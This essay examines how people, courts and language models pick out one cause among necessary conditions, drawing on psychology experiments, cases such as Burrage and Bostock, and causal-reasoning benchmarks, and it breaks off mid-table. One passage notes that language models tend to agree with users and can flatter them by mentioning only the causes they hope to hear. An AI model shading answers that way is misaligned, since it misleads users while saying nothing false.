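Thatch matters in three of the four possibilities, so Bob starts with a probability of 3/4 that his roof is a danger. If Alice tells him that the house burned because of the thatch, she rules out "drought alone", and the probability rises to 1. If she tells him that it burned because of the drought, she rules out "thatch alone". Thatch matters in two of the remaining three possibilities, so the probability falls to 2/3. Both statements are true, but naming the drought leaves Bob slightly less worried about his roof than he was before he asked.

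The example also shows that someone can know a condition was present without knowing that it mattered. Bob could see the thatch, but an assistant that left it out because he already knew about it would have withheld the most useful thing it could tell him.

If Bob were thinking of moving to a wetter region instead, he would need to hear about the drought. If Alice thinks the two decisions are equally likely, the two answers are equally useful. Once Bob learns from someone else that the drought was a cause, only the thatch is still worth mentioning. Harding and colleagues therefore don't need a separate rule against telling people about causes they already know, because trying to be useful usually rules that out.

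Sometimes an answer helps even though it names a cause the listener already knows. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason but wonders whether a birthday he forgot last week is another part. When Charlie leaves the room, Alice says, "Because you were late." Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter, since Alice would have mentioned it if it had, so he can apologise for being late without bringing up the birthday.

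Van Fraassen's critics objected that if people's interests determine what explains what, anything might explain anything. Harding and colleagues avoid this by letting interests choose only among actual causes. They reinterpret a passage by the philosopher N. R. Hanson in which a physician explains a road death by haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defective brake and a civic planner by tall shrubbery at the turning. All four cite parts of one causal history. On Harding and colleagues' reading, the audience matters more than the speaker's profession. If a court asks a physician who saw the crash whether the driver was distracted, the physician should not respond by describing the injuries.

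### What people infer from the cause someone names

Listeners draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of cause. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of Suzy, who needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. Suzy announces, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Her flatmate can infer that anatomy was more likely her weak subject, because people tend to name the abnormal condition when an outcome required both conditions.

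Kirfel and colleagues tested such inferences with the motion detector story and with animated balls that had to get past barriers. In one experiment, 154 people knew how the two causes combined and learned which of them another observer had named. They judged whether the named cause was the normal or the abnormal one, on a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal). The average was 85 when the outcome required both causes and 41 when either was enough. Since 41 is close to the midpoint, people learned much less from the observer's answer in the second case.

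Another experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal but not how the causes combined. We can calculate how much they should have learned from the observer's answer. When these participants chose a cause themselves, they picked the abnormal one 87% of the time in the conjunctive version and 33% of the time in the disjunctive version. Suppose a listener starts with even odds between the two structures and hears the observer name the abnormal cause. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the structure is conjunctive:

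(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

The participants' average answer was 74 out of 100, almost exactly this. If the observer names the normal cause, the corresponding rates are 13% and 67%:

(0.13 × 0.5) / (0.13 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.5) = 0.16

Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 here, but that is the probability of a *disjunctive* structure after a listener hears the abnormal cause. The participants' average was 27, so they were more cautious than Bayes' rule prescribes.

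Kirfel and colleagues observe that these inferences would work equally well if everyone had the opposite habits and named the normal cause in conjunctive cases, as long as speaker and listener shared them. This gives an assistant a reason to select causes the way people do even where this serves no other purpose, much as drivers have a reason to keep to the side of the road that others use. But not everyone has the same habit. In the experiment with 143 people, 80 followed the usual pattern, while 44 chose the abnormal cause in both structures. Those 44 also drew weaker conclusions from what the observer said.

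An assistant that names an odd cause can therefore mislead people without saying anything false. If it tells the kitchen's owner that the oil caught fire because there was oxygen in the room, the owner may think the oxygen was unusual and look for a leaking cylinder. In the motion detector story, where it takes two people to set off the alarm, "it went off because Suzy came in" suggests that Suzy wasn't supposed to be there. An assistant that picked one of the two names at random might accuse someone who had followed the rules.

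Poor selection also makes general rules harder to learn. In *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) had 298 people guess the hidden rule of a game with four urns. A player won by drawing a coloured ball from urn C, or from both A and D. Everyone saw the same ten rounds. One group saw only the results, a second also read after each round the cause that two formal measures of causal strength ranked highest, and a third read a different causal explanation. They all then predicted the outcomes of the 16 possible combinations of draws.

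| What participants saw | Average correct predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Results only | 11.93 |
| Results and the highest-ranked cause | 12.76 |
| Results and another causal explanation | 11.01 |

Participants who read the other explanations made less accurate predictions than those who read none. Citing the highest-ranked causes helped, but by less than one prediction in sixteen. Many participants who read those causes settled on the rule that C wins, which is right for 14 of the 16 combinations but misses the wins that come from having A and D together.

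Navarre and colleagues describe the other explanations as true but less selective, which is too favourable to one of them. When a player drew coloured balls from A and C but not from D, this explanation attributed the win to A and C together, although a coloured ball from A has no effect without one from D. Some of the harm may therefore come from naming a condition that made no difference, rather than from choosing badly among those that did.

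Listeners also draw conclusions from the choice of verb. Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, found that "caused", "enabled" and "affected" differ in how specific they are, and that people infer something when a speaker uses a less specific word although a more specific one was available. In an older example they discuss, a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, the gun fails in a duel, and an outlaw shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die but did not kill him. If an assistant writes, out of caution, that the dead smoke alarm "affected" the damage to the kitchen, the owner may think the alarm's failure made little difference.

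### Unknown listeners, many readers and welcome answers

An assistant may know nothing about its user except one typed question. As a default for a speaker in this position, Harding and colleagues suggest imagining that the listener will face other versions of the situation and must pick one condition to change. The speaker should name the condition whose change would most often alter the outcome. Suppose that one house in ten has a thatched roof and that every second summer is dry. Changing the roof would make a difference in half of the cases, and changing the weather in a tenth of them, so Alice should name the thatch. This calculation ignores the fact that nobody can change the weather. When the assistant knows nothing about the listener, listener interest therefore leads back to a form of intervention-relevance.

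The assistant can also ask what the user wants to know, which is worth the user's time if the possible answers would lead to different actions. Otherwise it can state the contrast it has assumed. If it says "Compared with earlier launches, the difference was the cold," a reader who wanted to know about the design can see that their question hasn't been answered.

Asking doesn't help when many people will read the same answer, as with an incident report or a public web page. If half the readers of Alice's explanation own thatched roofs and the other half are thinking of moving, naming only one condition leaves half of them without the one they need, and naming both takes only a few extra words. The explanation should still leave out oxygen, because hardly any reader would act differently if told about it. Readers also differ in what they consider normal, so they may draw different conclusions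 from the same cause. The writer can prevent this by stating the norm, as in "the alarm, which should have been connected, was not".

What people want to know can differ from what they want to hear. Suppose Charlie is cross about the lateness and the birthday, and would not have been cross about either alone. "Because you were late" is still true, and Bob hopes to hear it because it spares him a second apology. But he will infer that the birthday didn't matter and apologise for the wrong thing. Harding and colleagues score the right apology as 1 and the wrong one as −1, so by their measure this answer is a bad explanation even though it names a real cause.

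Their examples assume a speaker who knows the facts and wants only to help. Language models have some tendency to agree with their users, and they can do so without saying anything false by choosing which causes to mention. A cook who asks what caused the kitchen damage, and mentions the dead alarm twice, may hope to hear only about the alarm. The assistant should mention the alarm, because the damage depended on it, but it should also mention the unattended pan, because the cook will probably use that stove again.

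## How do courts choose among necessary conditions?

Suppose the kitchen belongs to a landlord, who sues the cook for the damage. The cook replies that the fire would have stayed in the pan if somebody else had not disconnected the alarm. An English or American judge has to decide only whether the cook's carelessness was *a* cause, and one for which the cook is legally responsible, not whether the unattended pan or the disconnected alarm was *the* cause. The landlord can also sue whoever disconnected the alarm, and may win both claims.

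Courts test one candidate at a time, usually in two stages. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court called causation in law "a hybrid concept" made up of actual cause and legal cause. To be an actual, or factual, cause, a candidate must normally pass the but-for test, which Robertson (2009) presents as the minimum for causation. Legal cause sets the scope of liability. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) shows why courts need this second stage with the example of a doctor who delivers a baby who grows up to be a poisoner. The victim would have lived if the doctor had not delivered the baby safely, but nobody would hold the doctor liable.

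### One drug among several

Joshua Banka died in April 2010 after a binge in which he smoked marijuana, injected stolen oxycodone and then injected heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Under federal law, dealers face at least twenty years in prison if a death "results from" the use of a drug they sold. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had combined with the other drugs to stop Banka's breathing, but neither could say whether he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to contribute to the death, and the jury convicted Burrage.

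The Supreme Court reversed that conviction because the heroin had to be a but-for cause of the death. (Burrage was still guilty of selling heroin.) A but-for cause does not have to be enough by itself. Someone who poisons a man already weakened by several diseases causes his death if the man would have lived without the poison. But the government conceded that it had no evidence that Banka would have lived without the heroin.

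The government proposed a looser test, under which it would be enough that the heroin contributed to a mixture of drugs that was necessary for the death. The Court found this too vague for criminal law. One expert had said the death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, and the Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, American courts also prefer the reading that favours the defendant.

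The Court argued that its reading matched ordinary English too. If a baseball team wins 1–0 because its first batter hit a home run, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, a sports page that credited the victory to that home run would surprise its readers. But these reactions depend on more than the but-for test. The opinion lists the league's decision to schedule the game as another necessary cause of the 1–0 win, and a sports page that credited the schedule would surprise readers even more. The home run sounds right partly because people have already selected it from the necessary conditions.

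### One but-for cause is enough

The but-for test protected the defendant in *Burrage*, but it can also help a plaintiff. Gerald Bostock lost his job with Clayton County, Georgia, after joining a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people because of their sex, and the question in his case was whether that includes firing someone for being gay.

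In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that firing someone for being gay violates Title VII's ban on sex discrimination. The majority reasoned that Bostock lost his job because he was a man and was attracted to men. A woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so his sex was a but-for cause, and one such cause was enough. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision* (2020) reports that some lower courts had wrongly required workers to prove that bias was the sole cause. The Supreme Court said that events often have several but-for causes and that the protected trait need not be the main one.

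The dissenters objected that the majority's comparison changes two things, since a woman attracted to men differs from Bostock in orientation as well as sex. A woman attracted to women would have lost the job too, so on that comparison sex seems to make no difference. The majority replied that firing both gay men and gay women is no defence, because the employer then discriminates twice. *Not the Standard You're Looking For* (Krishnamurthi, 2022) criticises the Court for relying on a supposedly simple test. The test is less simple than it looks, since the two sides disagreed about whether a woman otherwise the same as Bostock would be attracted to men or to women.

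### When no single condition was needed

In March 2020 the British government closed pubs, restaurants and many other businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19. Some had insurance against losses from an infectious disease occurring within a set distance of the premises, often 25 miles. Suppose a pub in York claimed on such a policy. Its insurer could say that the government was responding to the whole country and would have closed the pub even if nobody near York had been ill. The insurer of a pub in Bristol could say the same about Bristol. If this argument were accepted for every area, no illness anywhere would count as a cause of the closures.

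The High Court had avoided this result by treating the pandemic as one indivisible cause or, alternatively, as many separate causes of equal power, according to St John's Chambers (2021), a group of barristers. The UK Supreme Court rejected the first description in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). It held that each case of illness was a separate occurrence and that these policies covered only losses resulting from cases inside the radius. But it also held that every case existing when the government acted was an equally effective cause of the closures. A business therefore had to show only that there had been at least one case within its radius by then.

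The judgment illustrates this with twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each one a cause. Halpern's 2015 definition gives a similar answer. If fourteen people were needed, the bus would still have gone over without six of the twenty, but not without seven. Any seven pushers together therefore count as a cause, and each pusher is part of one.

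The Court also overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged by hurricanes. The insurer had argued that the hotel would have lost its guests anyway, because the hurricanes had devastated the surrounding city. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) explains that policies can now cover a loss with both an insured and an uninsured cause if the two arose from the same underlying event.

The argument that succeeded in *Arch* closely resembles the one that failed in *Burrage*, since in both cases one contributor belonged to a group that was necessary as a whole. The cases differed in what depended on the answer. A twenty-year minimum sentence was at stake in *Burrage*, and doubt favoured the defendant. The court in *Arch* was interpreting a contract, and both parties knew that an infectious disease does not stop at a 25-mile boundary. The UK justices said that no general rule settles whether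 one of very many contributing events counts as a cause.

### Do ordinary speakers agree?

Judges often say that they use causal words in their everyday sense. Güver and Kneer give good reasons for this usage in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*. Citizens have to understand the law to obey it, and juries without legal training help to decide cases. Researchers can also test the everyday sense.

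Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 Americans eligible for jury service. They read short stories modelled on Supreme Court cases and judged whether the outcome happened "because of" or "resulted from" a particular factor. Marcia McCormick's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the design. Each story had four versions, in which the factor was:

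- necessary and sufficient
- necessary but not sufficient
- sufficient but not necessary
- neither necessary nor sufficient

The bus example shows how a factor can still contribute under the last version, though that version may sound like it describes a factor that did nothing. Similarly, an employer could have three reasons for firing someone, any two of which would have been enough.

A large majority of participants found causation even when the factor was neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether the factor was sufficient affected both their answers and their moral preferences much more than whether it was necessary. Macleod concludes that the Supreme Court was wrong about ordinary usage, and that most people understand "because of" to mean something like "a substantial factor in".

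This is strong evidence against the appeal to plain English in *Burrage*, and it suggests that most Americans would accept the reasoning about the bus. But it does not resolve the Court's worry about vagueness, because people may well use a standard in conversation that is too loose to be a fair ground for twenty years in prison. Respondents in the minority were as confident as those in the majority that theirs was the only correct reading. So anyone who asks an assistant whether one thing happened because of another may have either standard in mind, without suspecting that there are two.

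Survey participants judged whether a given factor was a cause, so their answers do not show which factor they would have named. The second legal stage is more relevant to that choice.

### Two tests for the scope of liability

In December 1924, a New York shopkeeper, William Markowitz, sold an air rifle to thirteen-year-old Richard Kevans, although state law forbade selling one to anyone under sixteen. Richard's mother tried to return the rifle, but Markowitz refused to take it back, so she hid it. Six months later Richard found it, and he and a friend took turns shooting at a paper target on a cellar door. The target covered a hole, and a shot went through and blinded seven-year-old Charles Henningsen in one eye. The injury would not have happened without the sale, the refusal, the poor hiding place, the hole and the boys' game. Charles's father sued Markowitz.

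In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré describe two kinds of later event that break the causal chain between a wrong and a harm. One is a free and deliberate human act. If someone drops a cigarette in the undergrowth and a stranger pours petrol on the embers, the stranger caused the fire. The other is an abnormal event or coincidence, such as a tree falling on a man someone has just knocked down.

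The Third Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs, uses a risk-based test instead. Under this test, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. The table applies both tests to the rifle sale, first with what actually happened and then with two invented endings.

| What happened after the sale | Hart and Honoré | Third Restatement |
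|---|---|---|
| The boys accidentally shot Charles | Markowitz answers for it, because nobody meant to hit Charles and a child playing on cellar steps is not extraordinary | Markowitz answers for it, because careless shooting is a reason not to sell rifles to children |
| Richard dropped the rifle and broke his toe | Markowitz answers for it, because no deliberate act or coincidence intervened | Markowitz does not, because the law is not there to keep heavy objects from children |
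| A burglar stole the rifle and shot a shopkeeper | Markowitz does not, because the burglar acted freely and deliberately | Markowitz does not, because arming burglars is not what makes sales to children wrong |

The court ordered Markowitz to pay $23,000. Instead of using either test, it asked whether the seller's "active force" had come to rest in a position of apparent safety, and decided it had not. Knobe and Shapiro find this test inscrutable. They add that Joseph Beale, the scholar who devised it, thought a seller's responsibility ended once an adult got hold of the dangerous object, which points to the opposite result.

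The risk-based test works better when someone's job is to guard against other people's wrongdoing. In one case, a hotel left its safe unlocked and a burglar took a guest's jewellery. The burglar acted freely and deliberately, so Hart and Honoré have to treat the hotel's liability as a special case. The hotel's liability is straightforward under the risk-based test, because hotels lock safes to guard against burglars.

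### Is the later event more abnormal than the first?

Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that recent psychology supports both of Hart and Honoré's principles. Knobe and Shapiro use much of the same research to replace them with a single rule. When an outcome needed both the defendant's wrong and a later event, they propose that the later event relieves the defendant of liability only if it was more abnormal than the wrong. This rule is the legal counterpart of the finding that people rate Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be in the room.

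Medical mistakes illustrate the difference. In a 1937 case, a careless driver broke a pedestrian's hip and a careless doctor made it worse, and the driver was liable for the extra harm. In a 1918 case, a surgeon mistook a railway worker for another patient and operated on his left side, when his hernia was on the right. The railway was not liable for the mistaken operation. Hart and Honoré explain the first result by saying that careless acts are not fully voluntary, and the second that gross carelessness is contrary to human nature. Knobe and Shapiro consider both explanations forced, since the first doctor acted freely and serious stupidity is part of human nature. On their rule, the first doctor was about as much at fault as the driver, and the surgeon was more at fault than the railway.

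Knobe and Shapiro tested their rule on the cases in a leading textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, whose authors hold a rival theory, rather than running a new survey of judges or jurors. The rule fitted all five groups of ordinary cases they examined, which concerned later negligence, rescue, medical malpractice, suicide and foreseeable harms that came about in unforeseeable ways. It did not fit two further groups.

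The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Knobe and Shapiro ranked the abnormality of each event themselves, knowing how the courts had decided. For example, courts have disagreed about parents who discover a dangerous object and fail to keep it from a child. The rule fits either result if we rate the parent's carelessness as slightly more or less abnormal.

Wrongs like the unlocked safe make up one group that did not fit, since burglary is more abnormal than forgetting a lock. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that people do imagine burglaries when they think about a duty that exists because of burglars, but nobody had tested this. The other group consists of coincidences. Courts have excused speeding drivers who hit a child that suddenly ran into the road, on the ground that speed merely put the car in that spot at that moment. Knobe and Shapiro explain these cases by policy, since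 a driver should not have to insure everyone against bad luck. (Speed also leaves less time to brake, so some of the drivers may have been lucky themselves.)

The idea that courts follow everyday judgement fits less well with disjunctive structures, where either of two events would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a railway carelessly starts a fire, which merges with a fire that nobody wrongfully started, and either would have destroyed a house. In the experiments, people leaned slightly towards the normal event in such structures, which here is the innocent fire. A Wisconsin court reasoned in the same way in 1898 and excused the railway. Most American courts would now depart from the lay pattern and hold the railway liable. Their reason is that a wrongdoer should not benefit from the chance presence of an innocent fire, which is not a judgement about causation.

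### A stranger opens the tap

The clearest statement that the right cause can depend on the legal rule comes from an English pollution case. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained directly into a river. A low wall around the tank would have contained any spill, but the company had fitted a pipe that carried diesel to a drum outside the wall. The tap had no lock, and on 20 March 1995 an unknown person opened it and the whole tank emptied.

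Prosecutors charged the company with causing polluting matter to enter the river. The company blamed the stranger, and Hart and Honoré's first principle seems to support that defence, at least if the stranger acted deliberately. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the conviction. Lord Hoffmann, with whom the other judges agreed, wrote that when people ask what caused something in order to hold someone responsible, the answer depends on the rule they are applying.

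His example was a man who leaves the radio in his car overnight, where a thief takes it. The man's wife may say he caused the loss by leaving it there, because she is thinking of a rule about looking after one's things. The thief could not say the same in court, because the rule against stealing applies even if the owner was careless.

Parliament created the pollution offence to protect rivers and did not require carelessness. Lord Hoffmann therefore told courts to ask whether the later event was an ordinary fact of life or something extraordinary. A terrorist attack would be extraordinary, but leaks and vandalism are ordinary, even if nobody could have predicted the particular vandal, so a company that keeps diesel beside a river is liable for the pollution they cause.

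The same court later refused to apply this reasoning to a drug death. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for a friend, who injected himself and died. The court quashed the manslaughter conviction because the friend, an informed adult, had freely chosen to inject. In England, Burrage might have avoided liability for the death on the same ground, regardless of the medical evidence about the other drugs. On a related point, Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result in *Burrage* but did not agree that the same causal words must have the same scope in rules with different purposes.

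### What an assistant can borrow

The two stages correspond to two questions an assistant can ask separately: whether a condition mattered, and whether it is the one to name. If a friend had asked why Bostock lost his job, "because he was gay" would have been a good answer, since it distinguishes him from the straight men who kept theirs. But suppose an American worker in his position asks an assistant, "Did they fire me because of my sex?" If the assistant answers "No, because of your orientation," it names one necessary condition and denies the other, and the worker may give up a valid claim. The assistant should first say that both mattered, and then explain which is usually more informative to mention.

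A second practice worth borrowing is stating the purpose of picking out a cause. Australian judges do this with juries. *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, a speech on the website of the Federal Court of Australia, describes an approach in which jurors apply common sense to the cause of a death while remembering that the purpose is to attribute legal responsibility. An assistant asked what caused the diesel spill could say: "For the pollution offence, the company did, because it left an unlocked tap beside a river. If you want to know who released the diesel, it was whoever opened the tap." Stating both purposes prevents a reader from taking the legal answer as the answer to who released the diesel.

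Other features of legal decisions, such as the burden of proof, exist because a court must reach a result. The prosecution in *Burrage* had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, and it failed because the experts were uncertain. In an ordinary civil claim, according to Robertson, the person suing must usually show only that causation was more likely than not. Testimony that death was "very less likely" without the heroin might have been enough for that. An assistant does not have to turn a probability into a yes or a no. If Banka's family asked what killed him, it could say that a mixture of drugs stopped his breathing, that one expert thought death much less likely without the heroin, and that nobody could be sure he would have lived. That would be a better answer than "not the heroin", which is a bad summary of the judgment.

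Courts also have to end a dispute at some point, after any appeals, even if better evidence might turn up later. An assistant that blamed the cook on Monday can still change its answer on Tuesday if the fire investigator finds a fault in the stove.

Finally, judges sometimes limit liability for reasons unrelated to causation. Some American states have barred people from suing close relatives for negligence. Under such a rule, a man who drives drunk and runs over his wife may owe her nothing, but as Knobe and Shapiro point out, no judge would say that his driving did not cause her injuries. In 1866 a New York court held a person who carelessly started a fire liable only for the first building it burned, reasoning that paying for a whole neighbourhood would ruin anyone. The fire is still the correct answer if the owner of the third house asks an assistant why it burned down.

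## Which conditions do language models call causes?

A machine short-circuits only when a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. Did the black wire cause the short circuit?

Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, print one model's reasoning about whether a black wire's contact caused a short circuit. The model reasoned that neither the black wire nor the red wire could have caused the short circuit alone, so the black wire's contact was necessary but not sufficient. It then adopted a general rule that any condition necessary but not sufficient for an event is a cause of it. The model answered yes, but the expected answer was no.

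The model's reasoning before it states the rule is correct, and Halpern's definition also counts both wires as causes. But the rule gives the same result for the red wire as for the black one, so it can't be used to choose between them. Courts distinguish whether something mattered from whether people would single it out as the cause. The model answered the first question about the black wire, while the expected answer reflects the second.

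Zhang, Tian and Zhang describe errors of this kind as treating a necessary condition as the sole cause. The model did not go that far, since it never denied that the red wire was also a cause. Its mistake is closer to pedantic than to loose attribution. The paper does not show how common the mistake is. It attributes 42% of the 300 failed answers it reviewed to reasoning errors, but that category also includes flawed deductions in other subjects.

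The wording of the black-wire question may have contributed to the model's answer. The question comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of 23 difficult tasks for language models. Other questions from the same causal task, reproduced in *Prompt Segmentation and Annotation Optimisation* (2026), begin by asking how "a typical person" would answer. Zhang, Tian and Zhang print the black-wire question without that opening. If the model never received that opening, it wasn't asked to predict what people would say, and its yes is easier to defend.

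In another question, a coffee shop makes a profit on any day when at least one person orders coffee. Drew orders on Tuesday, as usual, and so do three other regulars. The expected answer is that Drew's order caused the profit, although the shop would have made a profit without it. A model that used only the but-for test would give different answers from people in both stories, because it would count the black wire as a cause but not Drew's order.

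In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) include a warning in their prompts for the causal task that being necessary does not by itself make something a cause. Their method beat direct answering in 19 of 27 comparisons across several kinds of task, but it also adds many rounds of reflection, so we can't tell from this total whether the warning helped.

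### Two models with similar scores and different habits

One printed answer shows only that the mistake happens. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader comparison, with 144 causal stories collected from 20 cognitive science papers and a yes/no question about each, which 25 people were asked. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to, climbs on too, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

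Nie and colleagues labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. This gave 48 yes stories, 50 no stories and 46 ambiguous ones. They sorted the models' answers into the same three groups and counted how often the labels matched.

GPT-4 did best, with 43.1% agreement and a margin of error of about six percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.4% and an early version of Claude 36.1%, neither noticeably better than the 34.7% that answering "no" to every story would have scored.

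The labels contain some chance variation as well. Suppose that the wider public is evenly divided about a story. The number of yes answers among 25 people then follows a binomial distribution, and the story gets the "ambiguous" label if that number is between 10 and 15:

P(10 ≤ yes answers ≤ 15) = 0.77

So such a story has a 23% chance of getting a "yes" or "no" label just because of who happened to answer. Even a model that predicted public opinion exactly would fail to match some of the labels.

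A single score also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. Nie and colleagues had experts mark each story for six features, including whether the event was normal, whether the norm was statistical or prescriptive, and whether the causal structure was conjunctive or disjunctive. For each feature, they compared the average rate of yes answers between stories with that feature and stories with its opposite. People said yes about 25 percentage points more often when the event was abnormal.

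Two successive OpenAI models differed on these measures. The later one, text-davinci-003, favoured abnormal events more strongly than people or any other model in the study did. It also gave more weight to violations of statistical norms, whereas people and the earlier model, text-davinci-002, gave more weight to violations of prescriptive norms. OpenAI had trained the two models differently, which may explain these differences. Yet their agreement scores, 41.3% and 37.8%, differed by less than the margin of error. A company that replaced the earlier model with the later one could have found its assistant blaming unusual behaviour where it used to blame broken rules, with hardly any change in the overall score.

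A stronger preference for abnormal events doesn't make a model more human-like. A model that answered yes for every abnormal event and no for every normal one would show a difference of 100 points, four times people's, and would get many disjunctive stories wrong. The averages combine conjunctive and disjunctive stories, so they can't show whether a model reverses its preference between the two, as most adults do. The stories also come from different papers and vary in many other ways, so features other than the one being tested may account for part of each difference.

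Models may disagree with people because they misread a story. To check this, Nie and colleagues asked each of four models to explain ten of its mistaken causal answers. The older and smaller text-curie-001 got the facts of the story wrong in eight of its ten explanations, while GPT-4 did so in none. In a separate test, text-davinci-002 identified the causal features of the stories with 85.5% accuracy after seeing a few examples. So at least some models could recognise a broken norm in a story and still not give it the weight that people do.

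### When people say no, and when they disagree

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, reused 142 of the *MoCa* stories with clearer instructions. They told models to give the answer that most people would give, or to reply "ambiguous" if people would be split about evenly. A model that calls every necessary condition a cause can no longer defend its answer by saying that nobody asked about ordinary usage. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made these errors:

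| What people say | Stories | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 10 |
| No | 49 | 24 |
| Divided | 45 | 44 |

The model answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. It answered correctly for about four-fifths of the stories where people say yes, but for only about half of those where people say no.

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty recognising when there is no causal relationship. That doesn't fit all of the stories, because people can decline to call something a cause even though the outcome depended on it. In one story, a company's central computer deletes dangerous spam if two people are logged in at once. Alice is allowed to log in during the morning and Zoe is not, but one morning both log in, and the computer deletes the spam. The deletion depended on Alice as much as on Zoe. Gemini answered that Alice caused it and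 explained that both logins were needed, much like the reasoning about the black wire.

Kazemi and colleagues treat Gemini's answer about Alice as a failure to take norms into account, since people tend to name the rule-breaker. But their table of examples gives "yes" as the correct answer, which would make Gemini right, so either the discussion or the table must be mistaken. People might well say yes here, because the outcome was good and the question mentions only Alice. One wrong label hardly changes the total, but it makes this story a poor illustration of the failure.

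Gemini did worst on the stories that divide people. It apparently got only one of them right, which the paper prints. In this story, a disjunctive version of the motion detector story, Suzy and Billy are both following instructions. Of the 25 people asked whether Billy caused the detector to go off, 15 said yes and 10 said no. Gemini answered "ambiguous", but its reason was that the detector would have gone off without Billy, so nobody could say definitely that he caused it. Its answer did not address whether people would disagree. An assistant that cannot tell when people disagree may present a contested choice of cause as settled.

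The other 58 questions in the task are directly about whether something was necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Gemini got 24 of 30 right on necessity and 17 of 28 on sufficiency. It usually gave the correct definitions and tested them against alternative scenarios, but it got some of the causal links wrong. In one question, hot weather kills flowers unless someone waters them, a neighbour doesn't water them, and they die. Gemini inferred that they would probably have died even with water. These questions differ from the selection questions in too many ways for a strict comparison, but Gemini was clearly better at the but-for test than at predicting which conditions people call causes.

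Longer reasoning did not help either. On the whole causal task, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, scored 54.0% and 54.5%. GPT-4o, which was not, also scored 54.0%, and guessing would have scored 38%. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the three models' scores are indistinguishable. Yet when the task was to count objects in a long list, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o 6.5%. More time lets a model count more carefully, but a model that uses the wrong test for causes can apply it carefully and still get the wrong answer.

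These scores are low partly because Kazemi and colleagues kept revising or replacing tasks until two Gemini models scored below 70% on each. BIG-Bench Hard's causal questions have only yes and no as answers, but *MoCa* also had an "ambiguous" label, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

### Supplying the selection rule

If models can work out which conditions were necessary and which broke a norm, they may only need to learn how people combine these facts. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested this by having models follow a procedure:

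1. List the events, put them in order of time, and mark the one that the question asks about.
2. Decide for each possible cause whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it counts as a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone did it knowing what might follow.
3. Apply a fixed rule to these answers.

In a conjunctive structure, the rule classifies an event as a cause if it broke a norm or somebody did it knowingly. Otherwise, the event is a cause only if its timing makes it more responsible than every other condition. Under this rule, the red wire is a cause but the black wire is not, because the black wire broke no norm, nobody moved it knowingly, and it touched the battery at the same time as the red wire.

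The rule matches people's judgements less well in disjunctive structures, where two events happen together and either would have been enough to produce the outcome. It favours the event that bears more responsibility, given the norms and intentions involved, while people lean slightly towards the normal event.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, HCR-Bench, with 1,093 stories. They started from the causal task in BIG-Bench Hard, removed unsuitable questions, and added 30 that ask about a different event in an existing story. They used GPT-4o to write 930 new versions, which moved the stories to new settings but kept their logic. Each new version kept the original's answer.

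Seven models that received only the story and the question scored between 58.7% and 64.9%. Answering yes every time would have scored 53.8%. The two reasoning models did worse than any of the seven, with 55.0% for QwQ-32B and 57.1% for DeepSeek R1. Asking the other models to think step by step did not reliably help. The table shows how some of the models scored when they carried out only the first two steps of the procedure before answering, and when they carried out all three.

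| Model | Question only | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
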